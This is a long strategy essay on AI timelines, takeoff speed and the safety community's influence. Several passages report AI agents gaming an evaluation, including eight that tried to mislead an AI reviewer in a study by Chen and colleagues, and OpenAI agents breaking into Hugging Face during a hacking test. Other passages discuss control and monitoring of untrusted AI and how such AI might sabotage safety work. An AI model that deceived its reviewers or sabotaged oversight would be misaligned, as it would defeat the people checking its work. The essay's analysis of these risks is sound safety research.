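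The note tentatively advises people who want to improve futures in which no takeover happens to focus on AI arriving around 2045. Society is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives then, because it will have spent more on prevention and learned more. MacAskill and Taylor see one good reason to doubt this. Today's models learn from human writing and so gain a deep understanding of human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. If AI comes late, developers may have switched to a less safe method. They also can't tell whether people will be more or less able to improve the future in 2045, since the field will know more but may have less influence over AI projects.

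Errors in the table would affect the advice to funders most. MacAskill and Taylor both rank 2035 first, but they agree less than this suggests. Taylor prefers 2035 to 2045 mostly because of her estimates for the last of the four failures, where MacAskill's figures for the two dates are almost the same. He prefers 2035 mostly because of his estimates in the row on values. Taylor calls her figures for three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row. If Taylor raised her last two estimates for 2027 from 57% and 50% to 65% and 57%, 2027 would tie with 2035.

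They started out thinking that the future would probably be better if AI came later, but changed their minds once they considered how likely China was to lead. They say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their main point is that readers should count the value of the future as well as the risk, whichever date ranks first.

### Ord's case for a portfolio

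Ord offers a way to plan without settling the ranking. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree widely, and someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates has to assume that the others rarely have better judgment than she does.

Many of these experts are very uncertain. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. In the forecast Ord quotes, he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who expects AI much later.

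Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever credible date suits her, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Or she might wait for experts to agree, which probably won't happen until AI is almost here and only the crudest responses are left.

Instead, he wants society to hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival. If so, the next person to join them could achieve more by preparing for a later date, even if preparing for early arrival has more leverage for society as a whole. Cotton-Barratt's assumption of diminishing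 returns leads to the same conclusion.

Preparing for a later arrival date means planning for a world that differs from today's. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the US will be two presidential terms further on, and a market crash may have ruined some of today's leading companies. China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Unemployment may have made the public angry about AI, and safety advocates may have lost credibility because the disaster they warned of hasn't happened.

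Ord concludes from this that people should be more open to ideas that are politically impossible today and less keen on plans tailored to the current government or leading company. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge, and careful about public claims that will look foolish if AI comes late. He also recommends spending less time on AI news. Greenblatt counts detailed knowledge of today's companies and politicians as an advantage of planning for early arrival, but Ord argues that this knowledge will lose its value if the date is wrong.

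One person doesn't have to prepare for every date. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts focus on very early arrival and that high-school students focus on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Projects can be divided similarly. Forethought gives detailed plans that use existing techniques as an example of work for early arrival. Its examples for later dates include building a safety community in China and supporting candidates for state office, who may later reach more powerful posts. Somebody then has to check that the whole range is covered, and Ord addresses that part of his argument to funders, career advisers and movement builders.

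Ord says he isn't sure what the field's portfolio looks like now, and Delaney would like somebody to measure it. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's essay disputed that the field was hedging well against early arrival, arguing that too many people were trying to solve alignment, which they were unlikely to finish in time, and too few were trying to slow AI down. The commenter also complained that research on problems other than alignment almost never explained how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If the commenter is right, a large share of the field may be rushing projects that need more time than an early arrival would leave.

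Some long projects may be useful even if AI arrives before they are finished. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that future AI researchers could take up an incomplete research agenda, so the early work would influence what they choose to study. This argument applies to written research, but not to a half-finished career in government.

A few plans hardly depend on the date. *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a plan which changes with every small revision to the forecasts is probably too fragile to pursue. The author's own plan, campaigning for an indefinite pause, makes sense whether dangerous AI is three years away or fifteen. Most careers are less flexible, and not all of the forecast revisions in 2026 were small.

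### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during the year. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

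Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much more after METR's November findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

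Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They projected the trend forward in several ways, and most of the results fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

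Most of these methods use data from METR's report or from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If progress at one company has been unusually fast, or if METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the projections will be wrong together. The group published quickly because of the urgency and warned that its models might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

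Other forecasts are much later. Ord kept his median of 2038 when he spoke to Wiblin in July, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Forethought's essay quotes Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast had an 80% interval stretching from years to centuries.

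The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. A company could automate its research well before robots can do every manual job, so a 2027 forecast for automated research is compatible with a much later forecast for robots doing all manual work. When a reader of Ord's essay asked for a more measurable threshold, Ord replied that he wanted to know the deadline for solving alignment. He said a precise milestone, such as AI doing 99% of remote jobs, would force him to estimate how hard the last 1% were, which hardly matters for that purpose.

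However, even forecasts of similar events differ by a decade or more, and the August forecasts needed a large revision within three months. This is good evidence for Ord's advice to keep a broad range. The revision is also a reason to move some weight towards 2027 and 2028, because the newest evidence points to those years and ignoring it means assuming that METR is wrong.

### One career choice under two forecasts

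Multiplier gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV would matter more. If she treats the end of 2033 as a fixed deadline, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, she would get the same amount done either way.

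Using a range of possible dates gives a different answer. The slow forecast below is based on Ord's published figures, with the gaps filled in. It puts the chance that transformative AI has arrived at 10% by the end of 2028, 27% by 2032 and 44% by 2036. The fast forecast starts at 50% by the end of 2027, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Its later figures, 70% by 2028, 85% by 2032 and 90% by 2036, are assumptions. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts.

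| | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of work in 2027–2028 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| Expected years of work in 2029–2036 | 5.84 | 1.4 |
| Total without the degree | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Total with the degree (later years × 1.4) | 8.2 | 2.0 |

The degree comes out about 6% ahead on the slow forecast and 23% behind on the fast one. To break even, it would have to make her 33% more effective on the slow forecast and 82% more effective on the fast one.

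Leverage can reverse the result even if the forecast stays the same. Even on the slow forecast, skipping the degree is better if a year of work before 2029 is worth more than about 1.2 times a later year. Greenblatt's figures for decision importance give a result that is just as close. Before weighting for leverage, she is present for decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points if she skips the degree, and gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 if she takes it. (Decisions after 2036 add the same to both.) If leverage before 2029 is three times as high, skipping the degree scores 90 and taking it still scores 63.

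That last calculation probably undervalues the degree. Greenblatt's reasons for extra leverage apply to scenarios in which AI arrives early, while the shares he endorsed are for decisions that people make early. If AI research is fully automated in late 2028, some of the most important decisions will follow in 2029 and 2030. Those decisions should get some of the extra leverage too, and a graduate would be back at work in time for them.

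If she gives the two forecasts equal weight and ignores leverage, her expected total is 5.1 years' worth of work with or without the degree. She would then learn more from checking the assumption that the degree makes her 40% more effective than from reading another forecast. If the degree made her 60% more effective, her expected total with it would be 5.8, and if it made her only 20% more effective, the total would be 4.3, compared with 5.1 without the degree. People who already do the jobs she wants could tell her which figure is more realistic.

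## Takeoff speed: how long the window lasts and whether AI labour can be used in it

People can use their timelines to judge how long they have to prepare, but takeoff speed determines what they can still do once AI has taken over the research. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). How well the crunch-time claim holds depends on whether takeoff lasts days or weeks, about a year, or about a decade.

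### Days or weeks

If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within days or weeks, there is no usable window. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan to use AI labour for protection doesn't work here, because people probably wouldn't notice the takeoff until it was too late. A donor's reserve would be useless. The only protection would be what people had already built, such as the developer's alignment methods and the security around its computers. Claim (a) could still be true, since starting the last training run might be the most important decision anyone ever made. But (b) would be false for nearly everyone, because people could influence that decision only through work they had done beforehand.

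A takeoff this fast could also follow a slow beginning. Cotra describes AI systems that excel at AI research but are useless for everything else, much as AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold but has no broad awareness of the world. For six months, everyone might see that AI was speeding up research without being able to use these systems for biodefence or even for safety. The systems might then happen on a design that quickly became superintelligent. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up over about a year is therefore some evidence against a sudden start to takeoff, but it isn't evidence against a sudden jump later.

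### About a year

Cotra's 12-month takeoff is similar to one that forecasters have tried to model. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that if companies went at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from the automated coder to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds a simple model of a takeoff of that length:

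pace of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff, because better models do better research. Total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a company uses half of it for research on more capable AI, 5% for safety and the rest for its customers. The pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as much computing power only doubles the pace.

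On these assumptions, AI reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, so the second half takes only about 3. By then progress is about 28 times as fast as it was at the start (10 × √8). Anyone who recognises the takeoff at the halfway point has about a sixth of the time left. The model shows that an 18-month takeoff may give much less than 18 months of useful warning, but it assumes the 18 months, so it adds no evidence that a takeoff would last that long.

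The equation also gives a rough estimate of the value of responding quickly. Suppose the company moves half of its capability research computing to safety. Safety's share rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%, but progress slows by only 29%. If the company does this on the first day, the takeoff lasts about 22 months instead of 18. If it waits until the halfway point, the second half lasts about 4 months instead of 3. The late response still has some value, because computing power grows so fast that a third of all the computing in the original 18 months happens in the last three. But the company then has to use that computing very quickly.

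A pause has a similar complication. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, notes that a company's computing power keeps growing while its capability research is paused. After six months its computing power would have doubled, so the research could resume about 1.4 times as fast as before. This supports Cotra's preference for a long, slow advance over stopping and restarting.

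In a takeoff of about a year, late safety work can matter a lot, but only if the people doing it are ready. In this model, a safety team that needs four months to hire staff and arrange computing power would miss the second half of the takeoff.

### A decade

A ten-year takeoff would leave time to build things that people would otherwise have to prepare in advance. If the safety community grew at Forethought's 10–25% a year, it would be between 2.6 and 9 times as large after ten years. Most of its members would have joined during the takeoff, so the resources that earlier members had saved would matter less. Claim (a) could still hold, because the decade might still contain the most important decisions of the century. Claim (c) would be much weaker, since "act in the 2030s" is hardly different from ordinary career advice.

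Forethought argues that institutions would respond better to a slow takeoff because they would have more warning before they needed a solution and would be more likely to have controlled or aligned AI to help them find one. It expects this to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and war. It also expects a slow takeoff to lower the risk of AI takeover. The most practical ways of preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and a trusted model is more likely to understand what its successor is doing if the successor is only slightly more capable.

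But a slow takeoff also lasts longer, and living with powerful AI may be dangerous even when nobody is improving it. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes state hazard, the danger from using a model of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger from training a stronger one. State hazard accumulates over time, while step hazard accumulates as capability increases.

Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a month, and the step hazard totals 10% in a one-year takeoff but only 5% in a ten-year one, because researchers have longer to study each new model. The total risk is about 11% for the fast takeoff and 16% for the slow one. For the slow takeoff to be safer than the fast one, people would also have to use the extra time to cut the state hazard by almost half, perhaps by improving biodefence. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Cotra wants society to spend a slower takeoff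 on protective work.

### How fast it is likely to be

Estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, so progress can speed up further progress.

If r is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes as long as the last. If r is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 6 months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so with the same first doubling, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months. Software becomes 16 times as efficient in about 15 months if r is 2 and in seven and a half years if r is 0.5.

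*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the available estimates. If r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The AI Futures Project's 18 months is the time until AI reaches a particular level of ability, so the similar figure here does not confirm it.

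A shortage of computing power might hinder an intelligence explosion. If the experiments researchers need must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. It treats tasks that are hard to automate as a smaller concern, because indirect evidence suggests they need not prevent an explosion if automation of the other tasks advances quickly enough.

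The post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is based on a 40-page paper that runs simulations using standard models of economic growth. One reader accepted that crude estimates can be useful when there is nothing better, but complained that the paper did too little to stress how crude its own were. The same complaint applies to any precise figure for takeoff speed, because a plausible-looking change to one input can lengthen the crunch from little more than a year to most of a decade, as the example with r shows.

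### Why later may mean slower

The length of the window probably depends on when takeoff begins. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in which AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Developers can copy new software to all their machines almost at once, but a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the fastest loops first, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software, while chip production would be more likely to set the pace of a later one.

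The other reason is that the same obstacle could cause both delays. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, researchers will take longer to build AI that can automate their work, and progress after that will be slower too.

Neither argument rules out a late, fast takeoff. Researchers might spend the 2030s stuck because they lack one idea, while companies keep building data centres. Whoever then found the idea could apply it to far more computing power than anyone has today.

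If the usual pattern holds, though, the people who most need AI labour will have the least time to use it. Forethought's 2027 scenario leaves little time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence arrives, while in its 2045 scenario people might be able to use a great deal of it. A plan that relies on AI labour therefore works better if AI arrives late. If it arrives early, people will have to do more of the work themselves beforehand.

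### What AI labour could add

Cotra's plan needs a window that lasts at least six months to a year without any special slowdown, but even a window that long would not guarantee useful help. People also have to notice it coming, AI has to be good at more than AI research, people have to be able to rely on its work, and companies have to assign enough AI labour to safety.

She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't assign enough. In her example, a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, but perhaps only 100 of them work on safety. Wiblin suggested that companies might agree to use half of their computing power for safety. If labour followed computing power, 50,000 of the AI researchers would then be working on it. The table shows how much work each company would get out of windows of different lengths, and how many three-month steps would fit if each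 depended on the last:

| Length of window | Researcher-years from 100 | Researcher-years from 50,000 | Three-month steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Six months | 50 | 25,000 | 2 |
| One year | 100 | 50,000 | 4 |
| Ten years | 1,000 | 500,000 | 40 |

A company might get much of the benefit by moving far less than half of its workforce to safety. If nobody else is doing safety work, and returns are logarithmic as in Cotton-Barratt's models, going from 100 safety researchers to 1,000 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. It brings 37% of the gain from going from 100 to 50,000, and takes less than 1% of the workforce away from other jobs. The papers that use the 18-month model assume that companies going at full speed would use 5% of their computing power for safety, which would be 5,000 researchers in Cotra's example. Nobody has measured what companies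 would do, so Cotra's 100 and the models' 5% are both guesses.

Getting companies to commit to a share would be hard. Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include AI help in their published safety plans but don't really say how much labour they would move. She thought an agreement between companies to commit half would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, which companies could stretch. It would also need regulators with enough technical knowledge to check what each team was doing, and she didn't think such regulators existed.

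Serial depth sets the limit in the table's last column. If a safety method takes four successive steps of three months each, researchers with a six-month window will finish two steps and have no working method, whether there are 100 of them or 50,000.

Faster workers might help, depending on why the steps take so long. If thinking takes two of the three months and an experiment takes the other, AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the step to 1.2 months, and all four steps take just under five months. If the experiment takes two of the three months, the step still takes 2.1 months, and all four take more than eight. Anyone preparing for a short window could therefore look for ways to make safety experiments quicker.

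People also have to be able to rely on the results. Cotra argues that checking everything would slow the work down, but not checking could hand AI the power to take over. Wiblin thought untrustworthy AI would be a problem mainly for alignment research, where it might sabotage work on its own alignment. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence, and one that wanted to hide its aims would have a reason not to help people think more clearly. She is fairly optimistic, at least for early systems, about control, which means methods for getting useful work out of AI that people can't fully trust. If control failed, people could still slow AI down, but they would have to make it safe without AI's help.

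### When safety costs the most

The amount of safety work needed may also change during the takeoff. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has analysed this as a safety tax, a broader version of the alignment tax. The safety tax is how much developers need to invest in safety, relative to capability, to keep a technology safe at a given level of power. Progress in AI can change both the tax and people's ability to make that investment. Most technologies don't affect that ability. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone negotiate a treaty. The tax falls if AI automates safety research before capability research, and rises if the order is reversed.

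The writer expects the tax to be fairly low when AI is about as clever as a human. Such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power, and one trying to steer its developer from the inside would have to hide its plans from people looking for them. The writer also expects the tax to be lower for very advanced superintelligence, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning AI. The tax would peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman.

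At that stage, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. The writer thinks capability research is more likely to advance faster because its progress is easier to measure, whereas good safety work may also require philosophical judgement. It may also be harder to persuade everyone to make the sacrifices safety requires, because people will not yet agree on which technical approaches are dangerous.

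If this is right, the part of the takeoff when safety is most burdensome may also be one of the shortest. The 18-month model ends roughly where mild superintelligence begins, with AI that beats human experts in every field and research running 28 times as fast as at the start. People would have little chance of negotiating an agreement at that speed. They would have to settle beforehand how to share the burden, and they would have to use the less burdensome early months to automate as much safety research as they could. They would still need to make the first human-level systems safe, because that problem comes first and nobody can return to it later.

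The writer wasn't very confident in this picture, and one reader questioned its optimistic ending. The reader gave only a 30–40% chance that superintelligence that did what its users intended would, without special effort, be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes. If the reader is right, the tax might stay high for longer, and a company that had borne it through the middle period could relax too soon.

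### How well AI does safety research so far

Whether the tax rises or falls depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research. Chen and colleagues had agents remove ten kinds of bad behaviour from small models. Their experiment also included a smaller test that is closer to Cotra's plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. They had one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of a slightly more capable one, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten behaviours together without making any of them much worse.

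In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit made up of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little time, but the agent had optimised its solutions against the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten behaviours. The stronger model was also only slightly more capable than the agent, scoring 158 on a capability index compared with the agent's 156. In a takeoff, AI would repeatedly have to align successors much more capable than itself.

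The human comparison in the main experiment is also weaker than it looks. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea, about two hours longer than the average for all seven.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents working on the same behaviour tended to settle on the same approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This didn't seem to hurt their scores, but it is a reason not to treat 50,000 AI researchers as independent of one another, since most of them may make the same mistake if the standard approach to a problem is wrong.

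The results on trust were mildly encouraging. The researchers detected cheating in 39 methods, but 26 of these involved nothing worse than resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of those eight reached the top three, but the researchers noted that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

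All of these agents had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model is used to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and separate computing power for experiments. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

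The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues whom Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring approaches but settled on one after 5. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways, but it spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over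 two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway progress is imminent. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, is the person Cotra named as a sceptic whose change of mind would carry weight. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Still, the grades were too low for a little bias to explain.

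Neither study measured whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Chen and colleagues tested well-specified safety problems, so their results can't show that AI would find an unknown danger or judge whether a new model was safe. The results from Kirgis and colleagues can't show how AI would do on the hardest safety questions, because they tested AI research in general. They also say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research of this kind.

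If capability research depends mostly on improving measurable scores, the two results together are bad for safety, because AI could speed up that research a great deal while remaining poor at the open-ended parts of alignment. Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect this gap. Their agents could test an idea in about half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

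AI with these weaknesses could still be very useful in a window of about a year. If engineering is 80% of a safety project and AI does it almost instantly, a human who supplies the judgement can finish a year's project in about ten weeks. If engineering is only half the work, she needs six months. The number of projects still depends on how many people with good judgement are available to direct the AI, and a company can't hire more of them at the last minute.

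## Influence: whether a small community still has a say at the end

A team with good judgement and plenty of AI labour can still achieve little in crunch time if nobody in power acts on its results. The AI safety community is small, but it is close to the companies that build the most advanced AI. As AI becomes more powerful, governments and larger businesses will want more control over those companies' decisions. The people now working on safety may therefore lose their say in these decisions as the decisions become more important.

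### What waiting has to make up for

As an illustration, suppose that a group's influence, the chance that a given effort of its members changes a decision, halves every two years. After four years the group has a quarter of its influence left. The decisions open then must matter four times as much as today's for waiting to be no worse. More generally,

importance needed = 2^(years waited ÷ years for influence to halve)

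The table shows how many times as important the later decisions must be:

| Influence halves every | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |

If the later decisions are five times as important and influence halves every two years, a four-year wait is worthwhile but an eight-year wait isn't. (A donor would experience the same decline as a rise in the price of influence.)

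Recruitment can make up for part of the loss. Forethought estimates effective altruism's growth at 10–25% a year. At that rate, a community would be 1.5 to 2.4 times as large after four years. If each member then had a quarter of the influence a member has today, the whole community would have 37–61% of its current influence. It would have to grow by 41% a year to avoid losing any.

This calculation matters only for influence that people use up. An employee can resign in protest once, and an adviser who asks a minister for a large favour may not get another, so both have to choose carefully when to use their influence. But a researcher whose advice turns out well this year will probably get a better hearing next year, so she has no reason to save hers.

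Influence can also vanish all at once. A 29% chance each year of losing all of it leaves the same average influence after four years as halving every two years. But only a gradual loss gives people time to notice and change their plans.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people trying to reduce AI risk should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before AI systems take control.

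Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the AI safety community could lose its influence. In the first, a developer still has a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build and release their own. Even if those systems take years to conquer the world, nobody can change the outcome. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no company or government will take the risk seriously, or the safety community itself may have fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth.

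That last possibility shows how a group can lose its chance to help before humanity runs out of chances to act. If the safety community broke up in 2028, a president might still be able to stop a dangerous project in 2029. But the community's plans and savings would not affect that decision unless someone else had already taken them up.

One critic complained that "point of no return" sounds like a fact about the world, when it depends on what people can do. Whether you can still stop a falling ball depends on how strong your net is. Kokotajlo agreed, but pointed out that he had defined the point relative to a particular group. The criticism makes the idea more useful for planning, because it implies that each method has its own deadline.

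For example, in an interview recorded in July 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that a US president may have to decide in 2028 or 2029 whether to agree with China to slow AI down. Each country would need to verify what the other's data centres were doing, and he wants engineers to start building and testing devices for this now. If developing and installing the devices took two years, the engineers would have to start by 2027 to be ready for a decision in 2029. An adviser the president already trusted could be useful until the week of the decision, but someone starting from nothing might need longer than the engineers to earn that trust.

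The critic also argued that someone who is pessimistic about alignment and expects AI soon should think most of the chances to prevent disaster have already gone. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss relative to the influence people have now, however small. His original post also allowed that people might lose control gradually over several years, and might already have begun to. If so, no single date marks the end, and people have to ask how fast their influence is falling.

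### Why influence may fade

MacAskill and Taylor argue in a note for Forethought that the AI safety community's ties to today's leading companies matter most if transformative AI comes soon. Those companies would then be more likely to use new safety methods and to take unusual concerns seriously, such as whether digital minds have experiences that matter.

If AI comes later, the field will be more crowded and a government may be in charge of development. MacAskill and Taylor expect that safety people would find it harder to reach the decision-makers in a government project than company leaders today, even with the extra years to build political connections. Safety people would have even less influence if development shifted to China.

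The note doesn't estimate how fast influence will fall, so it doesn't support any particular row of the table. It also mainly concerns closeness to AI companies, which is only one kind of influence. But the argument has a consequence for timing that MacAskill and Taylor don't draw out. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 may have more influence over the leading developers now than she will have at any time near the end. In that case, she should try to get them to adopt practices that will outlast her access.

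By late July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had kept its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after government officials decided it had similar capabilities. Safety staff could still affect how their companies built and tested a model, but officials now had a say in who could use it.

Competition also limits what insiders can change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress might soon need to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for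 someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So a junior researcher may persuade her whole company that it is going too fast and still not change its speed.

Outsiders have a different problem, because the most dangerous period may come before they see the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, perhaps long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, says outside tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

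### Why influence may grow

Greater public attention near the end may make up for some of this loss. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that politicians will seriously consider policies on superintelligence only after human-level AI is in wide use. He expects voters to care much more about AI by then, and people to have a clearer idea of what comes next. He thinks most specific proposals for superintelligence so far have turned out not to apply.

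But Leicht doesn't recommend waiting. He expects human-level AI to cause unemployment and international tension, and governments to struggle to keep up. He thinks they will get so many warnings at once that they may not recognise the important ones. So he wants people to start protecting governments' ability to make good decisions now, for example by preparing for job losses and helping people who understand AI to take government posts. He also thinks being early matters because the first sensible proposals can head off worse ones once the issue becomes partisan.

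His argument assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he says it doesn't apply to a very fast takeoff. It also leaves open who will benefit from the attention. If ten times as many officials are listening but fifty times as many people are trying to persuade them, each person gets a fifth of the attention she gets now.

Safety staff inside the companies may gain influence even as outsiders lose it. An early 2025 forum post advised people to consider jobs there and predicted that most of the benefit would come around the arrival of human-level AI and shortly after. It suggested that 11 safety-minded people inside would be better than 10, and 30 far better. But employees can lose their access in a day, and late hiring is unlikely to help much if the company has already locked down its most sensitive projects.

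A small community's ideas can outlast its access to decision-makers. If a company writes a safety test into its procedures in 2026, its staff may still be running the test in 2030, after the person who proposed it has lost touch with everyone there. Similarly, a working verification device can be useful to a president who has never met its designers. Influence used early can therefore affect late decisions, as long as the idea still suits the technology.

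### What insiders could do in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, who writes about AI on his blog, later put the number at 1,324 and named Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories.

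The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down later, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

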